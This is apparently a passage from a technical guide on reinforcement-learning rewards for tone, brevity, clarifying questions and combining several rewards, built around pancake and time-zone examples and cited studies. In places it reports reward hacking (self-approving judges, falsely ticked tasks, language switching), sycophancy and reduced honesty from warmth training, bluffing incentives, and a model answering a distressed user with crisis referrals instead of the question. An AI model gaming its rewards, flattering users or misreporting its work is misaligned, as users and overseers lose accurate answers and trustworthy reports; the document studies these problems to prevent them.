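A length penalty trains the policy to drop text when the penalty exceeds the reward the text earns. In the considerate pancake reply, the sentence about the eggs has roughly 15 tokens. At 0.0025 per token, its penalty is about 0.04, so a checklist reward of 0.2 for covering the eggs is enough to justify keeping it. At 0.08 per token, the rate that λ = 8 produces, the penalty is 1.2 and the policy scores higher without the sentence. If the reward gives nothing for the eggs, as with a verifier that checks only for 750 g, even the smallest penalty favours leaving them out. Before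 setting λ, a designer can do this calculation for a few sentences that users would want kept.

It is safer to count the reasoning and the reply separately. If the aim is to save computation, most of the savings are in the reasoning and tool calls, so the final message can be free. If the replies themselves are padded, they can have an allowance:

penalty = c × max(0, tokens − allowance)

With an allowance of 60 tokens and c at 0.0025, the curt and considerate pancake replies both receive no penalty, while a rambling reply of 300 tokens loses 0.6. Unlike Kimi k1.5's penalty, this one stops once the padding is gone. The allowance should vary with the request, since a user who asks how a program works needs more than 60 tokens. Toggle's method of setting the budget from the model's own successful responses would also work here, provided that a response counts as successful only if it covers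 everything the reader needed, not merely if it gives the right number.

This separation matters most on easy prompts. Wu and colleagues found that these are the safest prompts on which to shorten reasoning. But on these prompts correctness no longer distinguishes the rollouts, so length decides which replies training favours. A developer who shortens reasoning there and also penalises the length of the final message will put the most pressure on replies that were already correct and considerate. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduces this pressure, and starting the penalty only after accuracy has levelled off protects early learning.

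Effort settings need the same care. A lower setting can increase the penalty for long reasoning without changing the length allowed for the reply. A cook who chooses low effort then gets an answer sooner, and it still includes the number of eggs to use.

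## Rewarding tone and cooperation with judges and rubrics

A program can count tokens or check for an answer such as 750 g, but it can't tell whether a reply was kind, a question was worth asking or an agent gave up too soon. To train these qualities, developers use behaviour rewards, which score how a model acts or communicates separately from whether it completes the task. *Behavior Rewards*, a short primer, describes the usual method, in which the developer writes a description of the desired behaviour and asks a judge how closely the transcript of each attempt matches it. The primer attributes much of a model's style, including whether it is terse or chatty, eager to please or willing to disagree, to rewards that developers chose in this way.

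Some companies publish their descriptions of the behaviour they want from a model, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* also sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic says it plays a crucial role in training. Lambert points out in *Lecture 13* that a document like the Model Spec states the intended final behaviour, so users can tell a deliberate choice from a training fault. The Model Spec directly addresses over-literal replies by stating that the assistant should consider "the underlying intent and context" of an instruction as well as its wording.

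### A sample rubric for a coding assistant

A general description is too vague for a judge to apply consistently, so the developer breaks it into specific criteria. Suppose the user of a coding agent writes, "The dates in our exported reports are wrong. Fix them and add a test." The agent finds that the export uses UTC, so a New York shop's evening sales appear under the next day's date. The user hasn't said whether the export should use the company's time zone or each reader's. Brief requests are common in practice. The Cursor Research Team found that task descriptions from its own engineers' sessions had a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public coding benchmarks.

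Three agents all switch the export to the company's time zone and then write different final messages:

- **Curt:** "Fixed. Tests pass." (The agent did add a test.)
- **Padded:** "Great catch! Dates can be really tricky, so I took a careful and thorough look at your export code and made some important improvements. Your reports should be in much better shape now. Would you like me to add a test as well?"
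- **Considerate:** "The export used UTC, so evening sales showed the next day's date. It now uses your company's time zone. I added a test, and it passes. If each reader should see their own time zone instead, I can change that."

A simple rubric gives one point for each criterion:

| Criterion | Curt | Padded | Considerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the outcome: states the cause, the change and the test result | 0 | 0 | 1 |
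| Asks when the request is ambiguous: if two readings lead to different code, asks which one the user wants or says which one it chose | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not stop early: does everything the user asked for, or says what is missing and why | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The question in the padded reply asks permission for something the user had already requested. The judge needs the whole transcript to score the last criterion, because an agent could write "Tests pass" without having added a test.

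Vaguer criteria could easily change the ranking. If the rubric said only "communicates well, asks questions and is thorough", a judge might give the padded reply all three points and the curt one none, and training would teach the model to pad. *Behavior Rewards* warns about such imitations of good behavior. A reward for politeness can produce grovelling, a reward for thoroughness can produce needless hedging, and "be complete" often turns into "be longer". Criteria that name particular facts are harder to satisfy with filler. A developer can also deduct points for praise, repeated apologies and questions that the code answers. Before training, it helps to write a few imitations like the padded reply and check that the judge ranks them last.

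The choice of judge also matters. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the empathy of replies. The raters used the scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. GPT-4o picked the same reply as the raters in 78% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. An automatic warmth score based on patterns of wording matched them in only 31%, worse than the 50% or so expected from guessing. A developer who wants to reward empathy should therefore test the judge against people first, and have it compare replies where possible.

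### Kimi K2 as its own judge

Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a reward based on the model's judgments of its own replies. K2 writes several replies to a prompt, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. Some criteria describe the general manner Moonshot wants, such as clarity and fluent conversation. Others block known tricks, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the reply is good. Annotators write further criteria for particular kinds of prompt.

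Self-judging is risky because the policy can learn to approve nearly everything, as the one that judged its own checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* did. Comparing replies in pairs makes this harder, because the judge still has to choose the better one. Moonshot also keeps updating K2's judging using results from tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgement improves along with its replies.

Moonshot acknowledges that these rubrics may favour confident, assertive replies even when a question is ambiguous. A model that learns to drop both compliments and hedges could sound blunt, although each criterion is reasonable by itself.

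### Behaviour rewards at Cursor

For Composer 2, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication to the main reward for solving the task. It also penalised poor use of the product's tools, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. This penalty targets one form of stopping early, but a policy could also avoid it by never making a list or by ticking off work it hasn't done, so the developer has to check for both.

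Cursor watched for odd habits during training and occasionally added a reward to counter one. The model left long chains of thought in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. A developer can't predict every such habit, so someone has to keep reading transcripts while the model trains.

A single reward at the end of a long task is a poor way to correct one bad message. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, and the reward doesn't show which call was wrong. A confusing explanation is hard to correct for the same reasons.

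For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the point where the model went wrong. For example, if an agent ends a long session with "Fixed. Tests pass.", the training system inserts a short hint before that message, such as "Say what was wrong and what you changed," and recalculates the model's probabilities. With the hint, the chance of starting with "Fixed." might fall from 70% to 10%. For that message only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with the hint. The rest of the session keeps its ordinary reward.

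Cursor used this method for both coding style and communication. It describes Composer 2.5 as more pleasant to work with, but notes that existing benchmarks don't measure communication style well. Because the hinted model acts as the teacher, training can make good behaviour habitual if the model already shows it when reminded, but it can't teach the model to write an explanation that it is unable to write even with a hint.

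### Reasoning before ordinary conversation

A developer can also use an ordinary preference reward model instead of written criteria. *Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) combines such a model with the long reasoning typical of RLVR. In its method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the policy reasons before answering, and the reward model scores only the answer.

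The study includes 40 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. Each RLMT run had a matching RLHF run without reasoning. The table shows results for the two instruction-tuned models, which went through a short round of SFT before GRPO training. The chat score is the average of three benchmarks.

| Model and test | Original | RLHF without reasoning | RLMT |
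|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: chat | 10.1 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: creative writing | 55.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: IFBench | 23.8 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: chat | 23.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: creative writing | 49.8 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: IFBench | 28.2 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

In the RLMT experiments, reasoning typically added 3–7 points on chat compared with RLHF alone. Reasoning models trained only on maths scored 10–25 points below the RLMT models on chat and creative writing. Learning to reason therefore doesn't have to make a model a poor conversationalist. The prompts and the reward seem to matter more, although this comparison changes both at once.

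Neither model got better at following checkable instructions. Llama's IFBench score fell by a small enough amount to be chance. Qwen's fell further, but most of the drop came with SFT, which had lowered the score to 21.8 before reinforcement learning began.

RLMT also depends heavily on the reward model. Starting from the pretrained version of Llama, it scored 39.0 on chat with a strong reward model and 14.8 with a weak one. In one run that Bhaskar and colleagues tracked, replies grew longer during training, so developers who use RLMT to fix curtness should also check for padding.

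### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

A learned reward can reinforce a habit that no one chose, because nobody writes down what it favours. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't look alarming at the time.

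With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI traced them to a setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language and no self-seriousness. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. From these figures, a Nerdy reply mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other reply:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

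The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the rollouts with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI had wanted to reward a playful style, and a creature metaphor was an easy way to produce one.

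OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit of mentioning goblins spread to replies without it. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although they remained much rarer without it.

Reusing model outputs as training data then reinforced the habit of mentioning creatures. Developers often use a model's rollouts as examples for later supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples uses these words more often, so its rollouts add more of them to later training data.

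OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for the cause is strong, because OpenAI compared rewards on the same tasks and tracked mentions with and without the prompt. It didn't report a second training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how much of the rise came from other sources. The same reward comparison can reveal a bias towards flattery or towards any phrase that seems to be spreading.

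### When a style reward spreads

Anthropic has had trouble spreading behaviour it wanted, whereas OpenAI's unwanted habit spread easily. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Part of the contrast may come from what people notice. Goblins are out of place in a tax answer, so people notice even a small rise and see it as a spread. A developer who wants a model to be thoughtful everywhere will notice each setting where it isn't. If training raised the chance of a thoughtful reply in an unfamiliar setting from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, the developer would probably call that a failure to generalise, even though the same doubling in goblin mentions would look like a spread.

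Whether a rewarded behaviour spreads probably also depends on the kind of behaviour. Mentioning a goblin fits into almost any reply and rarely lowers any other reward. Brevity is similar, and a length penalty on maths problems also made refusals terser. Asking a useful question is different, because the model has to recognise each new kind of ambiguity. Other rewards may also discourage asking, as when a coding task rewards only a finished program and gives no reward for stopping to ask.

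Character training, which aims at lasting traits rather than single habits, somewhat supports this distinction. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic on an early version of the process. Researchers wrote descriptions of traits, and the model generated relevant user questions, answered them and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. Lambert also shows versions of one Llama model that an open project trained to have different personalities. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original model replies only, "I can't help with that." The caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one jokes about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. The training changed how curt the refusal was, but every version still refuses.

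In the same project, trained personalities held up better than system-prompted ones when users told the model to break character. This shows that a style can withstand pressure from users, but not that it will carry over to a different kind of task.

Behaviour seems to carry over to new situations better when a model is taught the reasons for it and not only shown examples. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour was often insufficient. Its best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or used richer descriptions of Claude's character. Fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also improved results on tests that were nothing like the stories.

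Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on synthetic documents about a spec before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec their documents discussed. These experiments concern values and safety, so their relevance to tone is uncertain. Still, a developer who wants an agent to ask good questions could train it on examples and also on the reason for asking, that a wrong guess wastes the user's time.

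To keep a playful personality from appearing unless requested, a developer should also score replies without the personality prompt and deduct for playfulness there. Filtering rollouts before reusing them as training examples would break the loop that kept goblins appearing in replies.

### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Changing a model's tone can also affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real chatbot conversations and had a language model rewrite the replies more warmly while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on factual questions, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

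On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. A warm model is therefore more likely than the original to give a wrong answer to a user like the nervous cook who adds, "I think it's 1,200 g."

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself raised error rates. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral ones. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter than the originals', but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

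Shi and colleagues think a different comparison was missing. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
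|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| CounselBench (empathy, 1–5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 |

The models lost as much accuracy when trained on the original replies as when trained on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth, caused most of the loss.

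These results don't fully contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, whose control used cold replies instead of the original ones. Concise, direct replies may protect accuracy better than ordinary chatbot replies. If so, warm training would look harmful compared with cold training but not with ordinary training. Ibrahim and colleagues also counted validating language as part of warmth, so their examples may have taught models to agree with users as well as to be kind.

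Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the worry about warmth. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version used a warm tone throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task: direct for maths, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most accuracy scores stayed close to their starting values this time. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models were less honest after training on the warm version than on the matched one. Llama scored 27% with the warm version and 42% with the matched one, compared with 50% before training.

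All of this is evidence about SFT. For reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues report one preliminary run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and an empathy reward. A judge scored how well the model understood the user's feelings, how warmly it expressed itself and whether it addressed the user's unspoken need. The reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

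Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so the policy can't make up for missing the user's need by sounding warm. The full reward also included a small length penalty and a judge's rating of qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but no part of it compared answers with known facts.

After 500 steps, the empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Maths and TruthfulQA scores didn't change, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. MASK has only 125 questions, so its drop could easily be chance, and the TriviaQA result is borderline. The run therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the training modestly reduced factual recall.

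Asking a model to be warm only where it helps preserves accuracy better than asking for warmth everywhere, but it also produces less warmth. Shi and colleagues tested this with prompts instead of training. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be warm in every reply lowered its TruthfulQA score from 74% to 58% and raised its empathy score from 3.47 to 4.67. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts raised TruthfulQA to 80%, but empathy only to 3.64.

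A model can also respond to a user's feelings and neglect the question. When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. A caring reply that doesn't answer the question is still uncooperative, so a rubric for empathy should include a criterion for answering it.

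### Rewarding a question for what happens later

Most rewards score a reply as soon as the model finishes it, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. If a coding agent asks which time zone the user wants, its reply contains no fix. The benefit comes a turn later, when the agent uses the answer to make the right change.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by the conversation it leads to. For each candidate reply, they simulate the next few turns, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see. They then score the whole conversation:

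conversation reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as the right answer to a maths problem. The token penalty covers what the user reads and writes, and never exceeds 1. A judge scores interactivity, or how well the assistant engages the user, from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average over the simulated conversations.

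Suppose half of all users want the company's time zone and half want each reader's. An agent that guesses succeeds in half of the simulated conversations, and its wrong guesses lead to extra messages, so its average token penalty is 0.3. An agent that asks succeeds in 90% of them, with an average penalty of 0.2. Ignoring interactivity, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for guessing and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for asking. If only the immediate reply were rewarded, asking would earn nothing for task success.

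The token penalty also discourages needless questions. If the code already showed which time zone to use, asking would add tokens without improving the result, so a response that asked would score lower than one that just made the fix.

The CollabLLM experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks with simulated users. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the version trained with online DPO.

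| Task and measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The trained model also used fewer tokens per conversation than the other two on every task. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On the document task, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply.

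The gains in task success are small. On maths, the trained model solved 33 of 200 problems and the prompted one solved 25, a difference that could be chance. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward included a judge's score for it, so the increase partly shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for. The strongest evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. Flattery could explain some of the satisfaction, since the GPT-4o update showed that people can like it, but it wouldn't explain the time saved.

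This kind of reward depends on the quality of its simulated users. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative essay, argues that poor ones could teach a model to carry on when it should stop and ask. In a training task with no simulated user, a model that admits it is stuck gets no reward, so training favours continuing to work. Adding impossible tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, may not be enough to prevent this. If the model can always discover early that these tasks are impossible, it may learn to report problems only early, and to keep going on an impossible task after hours of work.

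The essay also suggests that different suppliers of training tasks disagree about when a model should return to the user. A model that can't find a consistent rule may fall back on finishing the task no matter what. The essay offers no direct evidence for this, but a developer can guard against it anyway. The training set should include tasks that turn out to be impossible only near the end, requests whose ambiguity appears only after some work, and clear requests where a question would waste the user's time. The judge should apply the same standard to all of them.

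## Combining several rewards in one training programme

A coding agent can explain its work clearly and still fail to fix the bug, so a developer who wants both a correct fix and a good explanation needs a reward for each. They must then decide how to scale and combine the rewards, when to introduce each one, and how far the policy may drift from its earlier behaviour.

### Adding a tone score or making it conditional

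Suppose a reply to the pancake question earns 1 point from a verifier if it gives the right amount of flour, and up to 1.2 points from a judge for tone. The simplest reward adds the two scores. A gated reward counts the tone score only if the answer is correct. A banded reward limits tone to a small adjustment, here at most 0.1 either way.

| Reply | Added | Gated | Banded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate, 750 g | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
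| Curt, 750 g | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Charming, 1,200 g | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Considerate "I don't know" | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Curt, 1,200 g | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

When the scores are added, the charming wrong answer beats the curt right one. With a gate it can't.

Capping the tone score below 1 would also fix that ranking, but a policy tends to optimise whichever reward is easiest to earn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded maths models for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their correctness fell. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses to AIME problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points. When the length reward required a correct response, correctness dipped only slightly, and changing the weight had more predictable effects.

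Multiplying the rewards is a gradual form of gating. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes this reward:

reward = task reward / (1 + 0.33 × length / average length in the group)

The task reward can be multiplied by a factor that falls as the response gets longer, so that a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so brevity can't make up for a mistake. Adding a length term instead lowered the task reward at every weight tested, and Kimi k1.5's additive penalty made training collapse.

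Multiplication also outperformed ordinary GRPO on chat when Qwen3-8B was trained with a preference reward model. The ArenaHard score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 with GRPO and to 92.8 with the multiplied reward. GRPO doubled the average reply length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while the multiplied reward left it almost unchanged at 1,178. In a separate maths experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the AIME 2024 score rose from 52.4 to 57.1 with GRPO and to 60.1 with multiplication. No run trained chat and maths together.

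Multiplying the task reward by a length penalty works only if the task reward is never negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.6 would raise it to −1.2, which would reward the model for padding a bad reply. For chat, the experimenters therefore compared each reply's score with that of a reference reply and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

The banded reward follows Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. Their method, HERO, rescales a reward model's scores separately for the replies that a verifier accepts and those it rejects:

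rejected replies: from −α to α; accepted replies: from 1 − β to 1 + β

HERO keeps the reward model's scores in one band for replies the verifier accepts and in a lower band for replies it rejects. As long as the bands don't overlap, every accepted reply outranks every rejected one. On maths problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the verifier alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The reward model scored mathematical quality, and nobody has yet shown that the bands work for tone.

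### Where a gate fails

Under a gated reward, which adds the tone score only when the answer is correct, an honest "I don't know" receives nothing, however kind it is. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 on average under a plain correctness reward. With a gated tone score of up to 1.2, a considerate guess is worth up to 0.05 × 2.2, or 0.11, so the gate increases the incentive to bluff.

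A developer can add the tone score to honest admissions of ignorance as well as to correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0, and good tone adds up to 0.2 to either of the first two. With the full tone score, an admission earns 0.4 and a correct guess earns 1.2, so guessing has the higher expected reward only when the model has more than a one in three chance of being right. If only correct answers could earn the tone score, that threshold would drop to one in six. The tone score therefore changes how much the model guesses, and the developer has to account for it when setting the reward for admitting ignorance.

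A gate also depends on how accurately its verifier recognises correct answers. Tao and colleagues tested several verifiers on 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats. The strictest accepted 10.1% of the correct answers, and the best rule-based one accepted 68.4%. Even with that one, a gate would withhold the tone reward from almost a third of the correct replies.

Requests such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding" have no correct answer, so a gate can't be based on correctness. A developer could instead require a minimum score from a reward model, but *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that hard gates fail when the reward is continuous. Multiplying the rewards suits these requests better.

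*SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that handle images and text, multiplies scores for the decision to think, the reasoning and the answer. The paper reports that averaging the three let a model make up for poor reasoning with a good answer. But multiplying scores magnifies the judges' mistakes. If each of three judges independently and wrongly gives 10% of good replies a score of 0, about 27% of good replies lose their whole reward.

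### How normalisation hides credit for tone

When a developer adds rewards together, GRPO's normalisation can remove the extra reward for good tone. Suppose a verifier scores correctness and a judge scores tone, each as 0 or 1, and training compares two rollouts at a time. In one pair, a wrong, curt reply scores 0 and a correct, curt reply scores 1. In another, a wrong, curt reply scores 0 and a correct, considerate reply scores 2. Both pairs normalise to −1 and +1, so the considerate reply gets no more reinforcement than the correct, curt one.

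Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them together. The better rollout in the first pair then gets 1 for correctness and 0 for tone, because tone didn't vary. The better rollout in the second pair gets 1 for each, or 2 in total. (The paper reports these totals as 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

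The order also matters within a group. The table shows four rollouts for the pancake prompt.

| Rollout | Correctness | Tone | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate, right | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Curt, right | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Curt, right | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Charming, wrong | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

Ordinary GRPO gives the curt right answers and the charming wrong one the same training signal, because each has a total reward of 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that whenever rewards are added together, replies with the same total get the same signal, regardless of which rewards make up that total.

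Separate normalisation doesn't resolve every tie. If two rollouts are right but curt and a third is wrong but considerate, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so at equal weights they cancel and all three rollouts tie. Liu and colleagues say GDPO can distinguish this pattern, but it can do so only if the weights differ.

### Experiments with separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with separate rewards for the right call and the right format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, and 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which also distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2, reached 29.3% accuracy but produced no correctly formatted output. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward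 only from 0 to 1, which may be why the model failed to learn the format.

The maths experiment compares adding rewards with gating them, and GRPO with GDPO. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with rewards for accuracy and for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
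| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| Length reward added, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| Length reward added, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Length reward gated, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Length reward gated, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Only GDPO with gating beat the original model on AIME. It led gated GRPO by 4.4 points, which is little more than one problem on a 30-problem test, but it also had a higher average across the five tests. In a coding experiment that added a third reward for programs that run without errors, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer over-long responses and fewer bugs.

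Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, normalise rewards separately for a different reason. They show that ordinary GRPO mostly follows whichever reward varies most. For unrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the training signal is:

correlation = standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

If a tone reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated reward has a standard deviation of 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The tone reward's correlation with the sum is then 0.20, and the other reward's is 0.98. Normalising each reward to the same standard deviation before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

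In their translation experiment, they gave Llama-3.2-3B one reward for accurate Japanese and another for easy Japanese. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but partly because the model sometimes answered in simple English. A judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when training normalised each reward separately.

Fixing the reward worked nearly as well. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for separate normalisation. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced the shares to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge rated both methods' translations well above the original model's. Developers should therefore check the reward for loopholes before changing the algorithm.

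The test most similar to conversation combined a reward from a preference model with a reward for staying near the length of a reference reply. GRPO raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. Normalising each reward separately left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but it also means that training barely improved the model on either reward.

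### When equal influence is too much

Separate normalisation strongly rewards rare behaviour. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are right, all 8 are curt, and only one of the wrong ones is considerate. The considerate reply gets +3.87 for tone and −1 for correctness, a total of +2.87, while each curt right answer gets only +0.74. Ordinary GRPO would give all nine replies +0.88, so in this case separate normalisation favours the wrong answer over the right ones. A gate prevents this by removing the tone score from wrong answers, which is a good reason to combine it with separate normalisation.

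Separate normalisation can also amplify noise from a judge. If a judge gives four equally pleasant replies 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the first reply's normalised score is +1.73, even when the replies differ in correctness. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a poor choice when some rewards are less reliable or less important than others. They also tried scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation measured before training, which prevented reward hacking too and wouldn't magnify a difference of 0.01. But the measurements have to come from prompts like those in training, because the mean and standard deviation vary between datasets.

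Giving the tone reward a tiny weight in ordinary GRPO isn't a reliable safeguard. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents collapsed whether a side reward had a weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the weight.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to talk with people who have dementia, calls GDPO the state of the art for combining several rewards without crediting each turn separately. But GDPO adds up each reward over the whole conversation, so the policy gets no signal about which turn calmed or upset the patient. It also treats safety as just one of five rewards.

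GDPO doesn't always help. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, reports that it failed for a small search agent, while a reward gated on correctness did better. The evidence is one person's runs on one task, but it supports trying a gate first, since a gate needs only a change to the reward.

### When to introduce preference rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* largely avoids rewarding both tone and correctness on the same prompt. In the final training stage, reasoning prompts received rule-based rewards and general prompts received scores from reward models. Only the rewards for format and language applied to both. If the pancake question were in the reasoning set, the explanation and the reassurance would receive no reward, so the design relies on the model carrying over its manner from general prompts.

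The table shows how scores changed in R1's last two stages and in Tülu 3. All chat scores are from AlpacaEval 2. The last two rows come from Peng and colleagues, who compared the finished Tülu 3 with a version trained directly after SFT with their own instruction-following reward, VerIF.

| Stage | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
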